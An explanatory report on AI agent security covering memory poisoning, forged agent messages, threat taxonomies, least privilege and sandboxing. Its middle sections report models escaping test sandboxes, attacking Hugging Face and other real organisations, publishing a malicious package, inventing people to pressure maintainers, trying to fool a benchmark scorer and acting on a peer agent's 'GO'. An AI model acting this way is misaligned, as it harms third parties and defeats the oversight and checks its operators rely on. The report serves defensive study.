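Sotiropoulos describes an attack of this kind on Google's Gemini. An attacker's text entered the assistant's long-term memory and altered facts and instructions that it retrieved in later tasks, so its answers were still wrong weeks later. He expects the problem to grow because developers increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model. Unlike training, which the developer controls, additions to memory can happen while the agent is in use, for example after it reads a stranger's email.

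### Forged messages and cascading failures

Companies often divide work among several agents. The manufacturer might have a contracts agent that checks each invoice and tells the purchasing agent whether to pay it. If the purchasing agent doesn't verify who sent an approval, an attacker with access to the channel between the two agents can forge one. The attacker could also replay a genuine approval so the purchasing agent pays the same invoice twice.

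Sotiropoulos gives an example based on A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. An attacker copies a legitimate agent's descriptor, the record other agents use to learn what it does, and registers a fake agent with the copy. The other agents accept the fake agent and send it privileged instructions, which the attacker can read or change.

Authentication would stop the impostor but not every false message. If the real contracts agent has read a doctored contract, it will send a genuine approval for a fraudulent invoice. When four agents in a row check only that a message came from the previous agent, the whole chain depends on the first agent being right.

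A cascading failure occurs when an error spreads through such a chain and causes more harm at each step. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. Other agents treat its alert as fact and shut systems down, causing an outage at the company. ASD and its partners describe a longer chain, in which agents overload the system by repeatedly handing each other unclear tasks. Some agents then produce false outputs that others accept, and one picks a malicious tool that compromises a neighbouring agent.

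These are illustrations, not reports of real events. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced OWASP's threat list for agents, calls the dangers "not theoretical risks" but names an example for only six of the ten entries. Forged messages and cascading failures are among the four without one. Malicious tools and stolen tokens are far better documented.

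### Three lists of threats

OWASP's Top 10 has the following entries.

| Code | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hostile text changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits rights that the agent inherited or kept |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other outside component is malicious or compromised |
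| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False information affects later tasks |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent |
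| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts against its organisation |

ASD and its partners sort risks into five broad groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has too many rights, or somebody steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the organisation sets the system up badly, for instance by checking permissions only once.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, deceives people or follows an attacker.
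- **Structure:** trouble arises from the connections among agents, tools and outside components.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out what the agent did or why.

CoSAI's paper covers only systems that use MCP, but in more detail. Most of its 12 categories, numbered MCP-T1 to MCP-T12, name a missing or inadequate safeguard. The categories cover authentication, access control, input validation, the boundary between instructions and data, data protection, integrity checks, session and transport security, network isolation, the design of trust and privileges, limits on resource use, supply-chain security, and logging.

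The paper twice refers to almost forty threats in these categories but numbers only 34. Seven are specific to MCP, eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, and 19 are conventional, so more than half of the list would be familiar to a team that had never worked with an agent. The leak of session tokens at Mittwald is one of the conventional threats.

### One compromised tool under all three lists

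Suppose an attacker slips malicious code into an update of the manufacturer's scheduling tool. When installing the tool, the company let it use the purchasing agent's own credential, and the harness has not checked the tool's permissions since start-up. The tool uses the credential to pay $9,000 to the attacker, and the payment log records the transfer as the purchasing agent's.

Each part of this event has a different place in the lists.

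| Part of the event | OWASP | ASD and partners | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker compromises an update | ASI04, supply chain | Structure | MCP-T11, supply chain |
| The tool has rights that scheduling does not need | ASI03, identity and privilege | Privilege | MCP-T2, access control |
| The harness relies on an old permission check | ASI03, identity and privilege | Design and configuration | MCP-T2, access control |
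| The log blames the agent | No separate entry | Accountability | MCP-T12, logging |

The agencies put two nearly identical example attacks in different categories. They use the privilege category for a compromised tool that exploits a procurement agent's rights, and the design and configuration category for a compromised scheduling component that benefits from saved permissions. So the choice of label depends heavily on which mistake the reader considers most important.

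If the tool instead returned text that led the model to make the payment, OWASP would also class the event as goal hijacking, the agencies as a behaviour risk, and CoSAI as a failure of the boundary between instructions and data. The statistics from an incident database that allowed only one label per event would therefore reflect the labeller's choices as much as the attacks.

### Where the lists agree and what they leave out

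All three lists include prompt injection, excessive rights and compromised outside components, but they differ mainly in how readers can use them. OWASP's entries suit a developer imagining attacks on a particular agent. The agencies' groups more closely match how an organisation divides responsibility, since different people may grant rights, configure systems and keep records. CoSAI's categories are the easiest to turn into a checklist, because a category named after a missing safeguard shows what to add.

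OWASP's agent list has no entry for poor logging or for attacks that run up a company's bill with endless model and tool calls. Its older list for language-model applications covers these attacks under "Unbounded Consumption", so readers need both lists. The agencies mention that attackers can exploit memory but give it no heading among their risks. They also have no heading for people trusting an agent too readily, which OWASP lists as ASI09 and CoSAI partly covers as "approval fatigue".

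CoSAI's paper has no entry for an agent's long-term memory or for messages between agents, and it excludes general questions of model alignment. A company that relied on the paper alone could secure every MCP connection and still overlook the false note about Supplier 114. The paper analyses the 2025 versions of MCP and describes each connection as a session whose state the server keeps, but the July 2026 revision of MCP changed this design. CoSAI (2026) lists a second version of the guidance as coming soon.

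## Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

An agent can break into a system that nobody told it to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No outsider had planted text for the models to read or taken over their tools. The incident could be classed as a security problem, a safety problem or a malfunction, and the choice affects who responds, which controls they repair and whether they must report it. The Open Secure AI Alliance has since drafted rules on reporting.

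### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means achieving a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. ASD and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, the share of time it is running. The agent disables security updates because they require reboots.

Suppose one update a month takes a server offline for 10 minutes. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so uptime is about 99.977% with the update and 100% without it. Uptime includes the lost minutes but not the unpatched security flaws, so skipping the update gives a better score. A human administrator would know that the goal wasn't meant to rule out updates.

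The organisation could stop counting planned maintenance as downtime, which would remove this particular shortcut. It could also take away the agent's permission to change update settings, which would block the change whatever led the agent to try it.

Training can make such behaviour more likely. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model that cheats may be rewarded too, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. Before this training, it had not misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to this behaviour, though Anthropic does not consider it the only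 cause.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret text called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes, environments that limit which files, networks and programs the software inside them can reach. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure their full ability.

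According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, before these tests. Agents in training found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant it was, so staff repaired the affected service and the tests resumed.

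By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and more credentials.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and 700 joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Many had already got their flags by cheating, but had read that the scorer also checked whether an agent had used the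 intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Some agents refused to take part. Another paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it. This resembles the forged approval that could make a purchasing agent pay an invoice, except that no outside attacker sent the message.

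Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack run from start to finish by autonomous agents, though the company did not know which model they used. By then it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, begun replacing credentials and informed law enforcement. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used a model on their own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

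OpenAI's own security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. In a fuller account in August, it called the incident a "warning shot".

Several protections had failed or were missing. The sandbox depended on a supporting service with unknown flaws, and an early warning did not reach the right people. OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It found that the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. Both estimates come from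 tests after the event, when OpenAI knew what to look for. The investigation by METR and Redwood did not cover safeguards.

### Incidents involving Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious except a fourth, from January, which the company had identified in August.

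All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The models responded differently once they reached real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. It gained access to several hundred rows of live data.
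- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. Fifteen systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

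The third case is less reassuring than it first appears, because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns when Anthropic restarted it from various points in the transcript.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project to approve it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

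In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within scope. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Schneier (2026) read the prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction.

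### Security, safety or malfunction

Security protects systems and data from anyone who has no right to use or change them. Safety is broader and covers harm from any cause, including accidents. A malfunction is a failure to work as designed, whether or not it does harm. Classifying an event by who intended it, what was authorised or what resulted often gives conflicting answers.

| Event | By intent | By authorisation | By result |
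|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's false invoice leads a purchasing agent to pay $6,200 | Security | Security: the fraudster had no right to direct the agent | Safety: financial loss |
| The purchasing agent misreads $620 as $6,200 | Malfunction | Malfunction: the payment is within its limit | Safety: financial loss |
| An agent disables updates to raise uptime | Malfunction | Malfunction, if its rights cover update settings | Near miss, until somebody exploits a missing update |
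| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Malfunction | Security: Hugging Face gave no permission | Security: exposed data and credentials |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Malfunction | Security: the company gave no permission | Security: exposed data |
| An agent under test by AISI submits malicious code | Malfunction | Security: the project's maintainers did not agree to an attack | Near miss: a maintainer refused the code |

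If only a person can intend an attack, classifying incidents by intent puts the break-in at Hugging Face in the same class as a misread invoice. Counting the agents' own plans as intentions would separate the two, but someone would then have to establish what a model had understood, which is difficult. In July, for example, Anthropic accepted its models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that interpretation in September after finding that the models had favoured evidence that let them continue. Hugging Face could not have classified the break-in by intent during its response, because it did not know whose agents were responsible.

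Authorisation is easier to establish if investigators ask the owner of the affected system. AISI could permit its agents to use the internet, but could not authorise them to attack somebody else's project. However, this criterion does not cover harm an agent causes while acting within its permissions, as the update example shows.

An event's results are the best guide to its urgency, but they depend partly on luck. AISI's case would have looked very different if the maintainer had accepted the code. The owner's permission is therefore the most useful of the three for deciding whether to call the security team. An event can still be a malfunction that the model's developer has to correct through training.

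### Were these ordinary configuration failures?

One objection is that these incidents show more about careless testing than about AI. In July, Anthropic described its cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain, since one partner had built all four exercises. The models had been told to hack something, lacked their usual safeguards and had false information about the network. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

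This explains Anthropic's cases better than the others. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. AISI's network was open on purpose, so there was no mistaken setting to correct, though AISI now thinks the decision needed more justification.

A configuration mistake also does not explain what the models did next. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", meaning a willingness to pursue the task even when doing so could cause harm.

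Many security controls assume that an intruder comes from outside or has taken over somebody's account. In these incidents, the intruder was software that an authorised user had started and that was running where it was supposed to. Staff had less reason to watch it, and checking the user's identity would not have revealed a problem. ASD and its partners warn that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. Anthropic now counts its own models breaking out of its systems among the threats it must defend against.

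Security teams have long planned for dishonest employees, and controls such as blocking a sandbox's outgoing connections work equally well against a thief, a careless engineer and an agent. Organisations mostly need to change where they apply them. Anthropic had monitored its internal coding agents but reviewed only a sample of many test transcripts after the fact. It acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence for the exercises in question.

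### Sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5.2

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of what a model does when it finds a gap in its sandbox. Anthropic now runs this test, called Siren, on new Claude models before deployment. Testers give the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and place something useful just outside it, such as a file the model needs for a data report.

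Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of these scenarios, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as telling the model what the sandbox is and which rules apply, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. Such tests do not measure how likely an agent is to misbehave in ordinary use. In Siren, for instance, every scenario includes both a gap and a reason to use it.

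Misbehaviour could be much rarer where sandboxes are sound, or more common on tasks that reward persistence. In Anthropic's re-creation of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites separate behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company said little about whether this improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much. If recognising a test also affected the model's choices in the sandbox tests, their results could understate how often Mythos 5.2 would use such a gap in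 real work.

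## Agent identity and least privilege

An agent can do only what other systems allow, unless it finds a flaw to exploit, as OpenAI's agents did. Limiting its permissions reduces the damage from a false invoice, a compromised tool or a mistake by the model. But the systems that enforce those limits must first identify the agent making a request.

Authentication is checking who is making a request, and authorisation is deciding whether to allow it. Delegation is giving a person or agent part of one's authority, as a purchasing manager does when she lets an agent pay invoices for her. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the rights its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

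### Why an agent needs its own identity

Giving the purchasing agent the purchasing manager's login would be the quickest way to connect it to the company's systems. The payment system would then authenticate the manager, not the agent, and the agent could do everything she can. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, calls the result an "over-privileged deputy" because anyone who compromises the agent gains the manager's full authority.

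A shared login also makes the audit log less useful. The log would show that the manager paid $6,200 at 14:05, whether she made the payment herself, the agent made it, or a thief used her password. If the payment turned out to be fraudulent, the company couldn't block the agent's access without blocking the manager's too.

ASD and its partners therefore advise developers to make each agent a distinct principal, something a system can identify and grant rights to, with its own keys or certificates. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) specifies that each log entry should name the agent, the user it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. Each entry should also include a number that links it to related entries in other systems. An investigator could then see that the purchasing agent had made the payment on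 the manager's behalf.

This works only if agents don't share identities. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, Karthik Rampalli described agents that start sub-agents and let them use the same credential. To the system receiving them, all the requests seem to come from the first agent.

### From certificate to payment

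Kasselman and his co-authors work for companies that include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. They combine existing protocols instead of inventing a new one. For the purchasing agent, the process could go like this:

1. The company gives the agent a unique identifier. One common format comes from SPIFFE, an open framework for identifying programs, and combines the company's domain with a name for the agent.
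2. When the agent starts, a provisioning service checks evidence such as which software is running and where. It then issues a certificate that ties the identifier to a secret cryptographic key. The certificate soon expires, and the service renews it automatically.
3. The harness uses the key to prove the agent's identity to an authorisation server and requests an access token through OAuth. The token names the agent and the manager, lists the permitted actions and expires after, say, ten minutes.
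4. The harness sends the token with the payment request. The payment system checks that the token is genuine and current, and compares the request with its policy before it moves any money.

Many companies give an agent a static API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who copies it, often for months. Kasselman and colleagues call this an "antipattern". They also require developers to keep all credentials away from the language model. The harness can attach a token to a request without putting the token in the model's context, so a hostile email can't make the model reveal it.

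An access token may still allow several payments during its ten minutes. To limit payments further, the payment system can exchange the access token for a transaction token before passing the request among its internal services. A transaction token can include the amount, so a thief who finds one in a log file can't use it to make a larger payment.

The policy can be written in a language such as Cedar, which Amazon contributed to the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. A rule might let the purchasing agent pay an invoice if the amount is at most $10,000 and the account number matches the contract record. Ordinary software evaluates the rule, so the same request always gets the same answer.

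ASD and its partners want a central service to make this decision for every request, not just once at start-up. But an outage of that service would then stop every payment.

### Delegation chains

Suppose the manager delegates to the purchasing agent, which asks a scheduling agent to arrange a delivery, which in turn asks a carrier's agent to book a truck. This is a delegation chain. The rule for such chains, called attenuation, is that each step may pass on the same rights or fewer, never more. If R₀ is the set of rights at the start and R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets after each step, then:

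R₀ ⊇ R₁ ⊇ R₂ ⊇ R₃

The purchasing agent might give the scheduling agent only the right to book deliveries from Supplier 114 this week, and the scheduling agent might pass on only the right to book one truck on Tuesday. An attacker who took over the scheduling agent could book unwanted trucks but couldn't use its delegated rights to make payments.

Within one company, the authorisation server can check that each step obeyed the rule. But the carrier is a separate organisation, and Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism lets it verify the whole chain for itself. He wants the carrier to be able to confirm, from the credentials it receives, that no step added rights and that no agent changed the name of the person it was acting for.

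Reece also wants the carrier to do this without contacting the manufacturer during each request, which would add delay and make bookings depend on the manufacturer's servers. But the carrier may then not know that the manufacturer has cancelled a delegation, so he proposes a locally stored list of cancellations with a maximum age. If that age is 15 minutes, a cancelled delegation could keep working for up to 15 minutes, and a carrier with an older list would have to refuse the request.

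Some people working on these protocols see less need for new ones. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how Kasselman's group came together, calls the problem "an assembly gap" rather than a gap in standards. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell and Parecki, 2026) describes one of the parts to be assembled. An agent exchanges its token within its own organisation for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the other organisation's authorisation server, which issues a new token.

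The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The exchange works if the carrier's server already trusts the manufacturer's, which is realistic for a company with three regular carriers. Reece is mainly concerned with organisations that have no prior agreement, such as a carrier the scheduling agent found that morning.

### The purchasing agent's rights before and after scoping

An agent that acts for a user should be able to do something only if both the agent and the user have the right to do it. Reece makes this a requirement. Adding the limits of the current task gives the intersection rule:

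effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

Here is how the rule would apply when the manager asks the agent to pay Supplier 114's $6,200 invoice.

| Right | Manager | Agent | Task | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read contracts | All | All | Supplier 114's | Supplier 114's |
| Change contracts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Make payments | Up to $50,000 each | Up to $10,000 each | One of $6,200, to the account in the contract | One of $6,200, to the account in the contract |
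| Send email | To anyone | To suppliers | To Supplier 114 | To Supplier 114 |
| Read payroll records | Yes | No | No | No |

The user's rights limit what the agent can do, even when the agent's own rights are narrow. If a junior buyer with a $5,000 limit asks the agent to pay the same invoice, the agent's own limit would allow the payment, but the intersection of the agent's and the buyer's rights would not. The buyer therefore can't use the agent as a confused deputy to get around the $5,000 limit.

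Suppose a thief obtains the agent's credential and can make 20 payments before anyone notices. With the manager's login, the thief could take 20 × $50,000, or $1 million, and also alter contracts and read payroll records. With a credential that carries all the agent's own rights but none of the manager's, the thief could take at most 20 × $10,000, or $200,000. With a token for this one task, the thief could trigger only a single payment of $6,200 to the supplier's real account, so the main loss would be one supplier's confidential prices.

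An attacker who takes over the harness itself could do more damage, because the harness receives a new token for each task. The loss then depends on how the company sets each task's scope. If the authorisation server copied the amount and account number from incoming emails, a fraudster could set the scope by emailing a fake invoice. The server should instead take the account number from the contract record and check the amount against an order.

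### What the guidance asks for

ASD and its partners recommend a trusted registry of agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in it, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. That comparison could expose a test agent that somebody forgot to switch off. The registry could also block the impostor in Sotiropoulos's example, which copied another agent's description, as long as it is used to check keys and not just descriptions.

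The agencies also want agents and services to authenticate each other through mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. They recommend it "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS is poorly suited to that purpose because it authenticates the connection but leaves no signed record of each message. Kasselman and colleagues point out that many networks route traffic through intermediaries that end one encrypted connection and open another, so the final service may not receive the agent's certificate. Signing each message addresses both problems, and the agencies separately recommend signing commands.

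The guidance prohibits agents from changing their own privileges or starting unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. For high-impact actions, agents should obtain credentials just before they need them and give fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged call.

Much of this is easy to audit. An auditor can present an unregistered key and see whether the payment system rejects it, or ask for the expiry time of every current delegation. It is much harder to decide whether an agent's rights are the minimum for its task, and the agencies offer no method for doing so.

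### The protocols behind it

OAuth and SPIFFE are already widely used, but several of the additions for agents are still drafts. In 2026, the IETF's working group on identity for workloads (running programs) adopted Kasselman's framework and replaced it with a group draft. By adopting it, the group agreed to work on the text but did not approve it as a standard. At the July meeting, one participant objected that the draft mixed up definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. The second objection could matter in practice because a company might run its own purchasing agent as a program with a certificate but rent another as an online service that offers only a password.

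*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, adapts the framework to such rented agents, where a platform runs many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent an identifier that it never reuses and signs the agent's requests for access. A customer's systems need to establish trust in the platform only once, not for each agent.

Cross App Access addresses a gap in an employer's oversight. Employees often log in to all their work applications through one identity provider. *ID JWT Authz Grant* (Parecki, 2026) explains that if an employee connects an agent to the contract database through ordinary OAuth, the two applications communicate directly and the connection isn't visible to the identity provider. Cross App Access sends the request through the identity provider, where the employer can apply its rules. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization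 Grant* (McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) is a later version of Parecki's draft.

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance are building software for some of these protocols. NVIDIA reported in August 2026 that Okta is writing example code that uses Cross App Access to connect sandboxed agents to business applications. Hewlett Packard Enterprise contributes to SPIFFE and to SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. These contributions make the protocols easier to adopt, but they don't show how many companies have adopted them.

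### How common excess rights are

Computer systems were granting far more permissions than were used before AI agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub were over-privileged. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but agents often get their access through the same accounts and tokens.

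Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools, but with a common type of broad access token it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach.

An agent may also choose to use rights it doesn't need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent could read the calendar alone or use a tool that also opened emails and files. The researchers made narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, and counted how often a model used a broader tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

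Six models used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even the better models used broader tools much more often after narrow ones failed. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

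Newer models may do better, and real tools may fail less often than the simulated ones, but the result suggests that a company shouldn't give an agent a broad tool as a backup and expect the model to avoid it. *FORTIS* (2026) found similar behavior without any attack. When asked to act on several items, models chose a tool with access to all of them when they could have used a narrower tool on each.

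### When nobody knows the needed rights in advance

A task such as "Reduce what we spend on packaging" does not come with an obvious list of permissions, as paying one invoice does. The agent might need to read old invoices, compare contracts, ask new suppliers for quotes or change an order, and it may discover some of these needs only halfway through. The framework by Kasselman and colleagues does not cover how to translate a task into permissions.

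The same action can also be necessary for one task and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (2026) treats an action as excessive if it goes beyond what the user's request authorised, or if the agent could have completed the task without it. The second condition is easier to test after the task than before it.

One approach is to predict from a task's description which permissions the agent will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 (safest) to 3 (riskiest), so an agent with all of them scored 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions lowered the average score by 27.9%, to 22.35. Also limiting them to the permissions that a small language model predicted for each task brought the total reduction to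 84.4%, for an average score of 4.85.

These reductions removed at least one necessary permission in 23 of the 100 test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks, and no version he tested met that standard. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the method's success, because it compares the system with an agent that has every permission in the company and counts the removal of necessary permissions as a success. Still, the gap between department limits and task limits is large enough to suggest that job roles are too coarse a basis for an agent's rights.

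Predictions also depend on the text they use being trustworthy. Noyan warns that his model will grant too many rights if an attacker can alter the task description. A company could reduce this risk by predicting rights from the manager's request before the agent reads any outside material, but the agent then couldn't gain rights it turns out to need later.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts which permissions a user would grant. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but its accuracy was only 66.9% for users with no history of such choices. The accompanying study found that people give agents more access than necessary, so even a model that predicted their choices perfectly could grant too much.

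Asking the user each time an agent needs another right avoids these predictions but creates many interruptions. Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise in which an agent starts with a few rights and can borrow more, within limits set by its owner. Each borrowed right expires and draws on a budget that refills over time. In their example, the right to read has a weight of 1, the right to write 3 and the right to administer 9, so borrowing powerful rights for long periods uses up the budget quickly.

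The agent sees these costs when it plans and can return rights it no longer needs. A hostile instruction might lead it to ignore the costs, but the budget would still limit how much extra authority it could hold. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea. A budget large enough for a difficult task might also allow an attack.

### Misuse within the permitted scope

Even an exact list of rights can't prevent every harmful action. Reece says that limits on delegated authority don't stop an agent from misusing authority it legitimately holds, for example after a prompt injection. If Supplier 114 bills the manufacturer for goods it never delivered, the manager's rights, the agent's rights and the task's scope may all allow the payment.

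Combinations of permitted actions are harder still to control. Suppose the manager asks the agent to negotiate better prices with three packaging suppliers, which requires reading all three contracts and emailing all three companies. One supplier hides an instruction in its reply, and the agent follows it and sends that supplier its competitors' prices. The agent was allowed to read each contract and email each supplier, so a policy that checks each request separately would allow every step.

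## Isolation and limits on what untrusted data can trigger

When a hidden instruction from a supplier makes the purchasing agent email that supplier two competitors' prices, the agent has permission for every step. Two further kinds of control can limit the damage. Isolation, for example in a sandbox, limits what the agent's software can reach. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and checks this before the agent acts, which limits what untrusted text can make the agent do.

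Sandboxes and information-flow control each catch attacks that the other misses. The fake MCP servers that Apiiro found on GitHub fetched malware seconds after a user started them. Information-flow control checks tool calls, so it would have missed this attack, which didn't need any. A sandbox that blocked unknown internet addresses would have stopped the download.

A sandbox wouldn't stop the price leak, because it has to allow connections to both the contract database and the mail server for the agent to do its job. Information-flow control could block the email because its text draws on contracts the recipient isn't allowed to read.

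The malicious email tool postmark-mcp would probably have got past both a check on tool calls and a sandbox. It added its hidden copy of the email after any such check would have run, and a sandbox for an email tool has to let email out.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

An operating system runs each program as a process with its own memory, but programs under the same user account can usually open the same files. An agent that runs as an ordinary process on the purchasing manager's laptop can therefore read her documents.

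A container gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine's files, network and other programs. But it shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let code break out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to break out. A virtual machine is therefore usually the stronger boundary, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

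A sandbox's settings matter as much as its type. If staff connect a shared company folder to a virtual machine, the agent inside can read the folder without escaping. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through flaws in a service it depended on.

### Why NOOA's checks are not a boundary

Agents built with NVIDIA's research framework NOOA can act by writing Python code. Before running the code, the framework inspects its structure and rejects modules on a deny-list. In the software's documentation, NVIDIA calls these checks "defense-in-depth guardrails, not a containment boundary". NOOA's own protections are therefore meant to catch common mistakes, not to contain code designed to escape.

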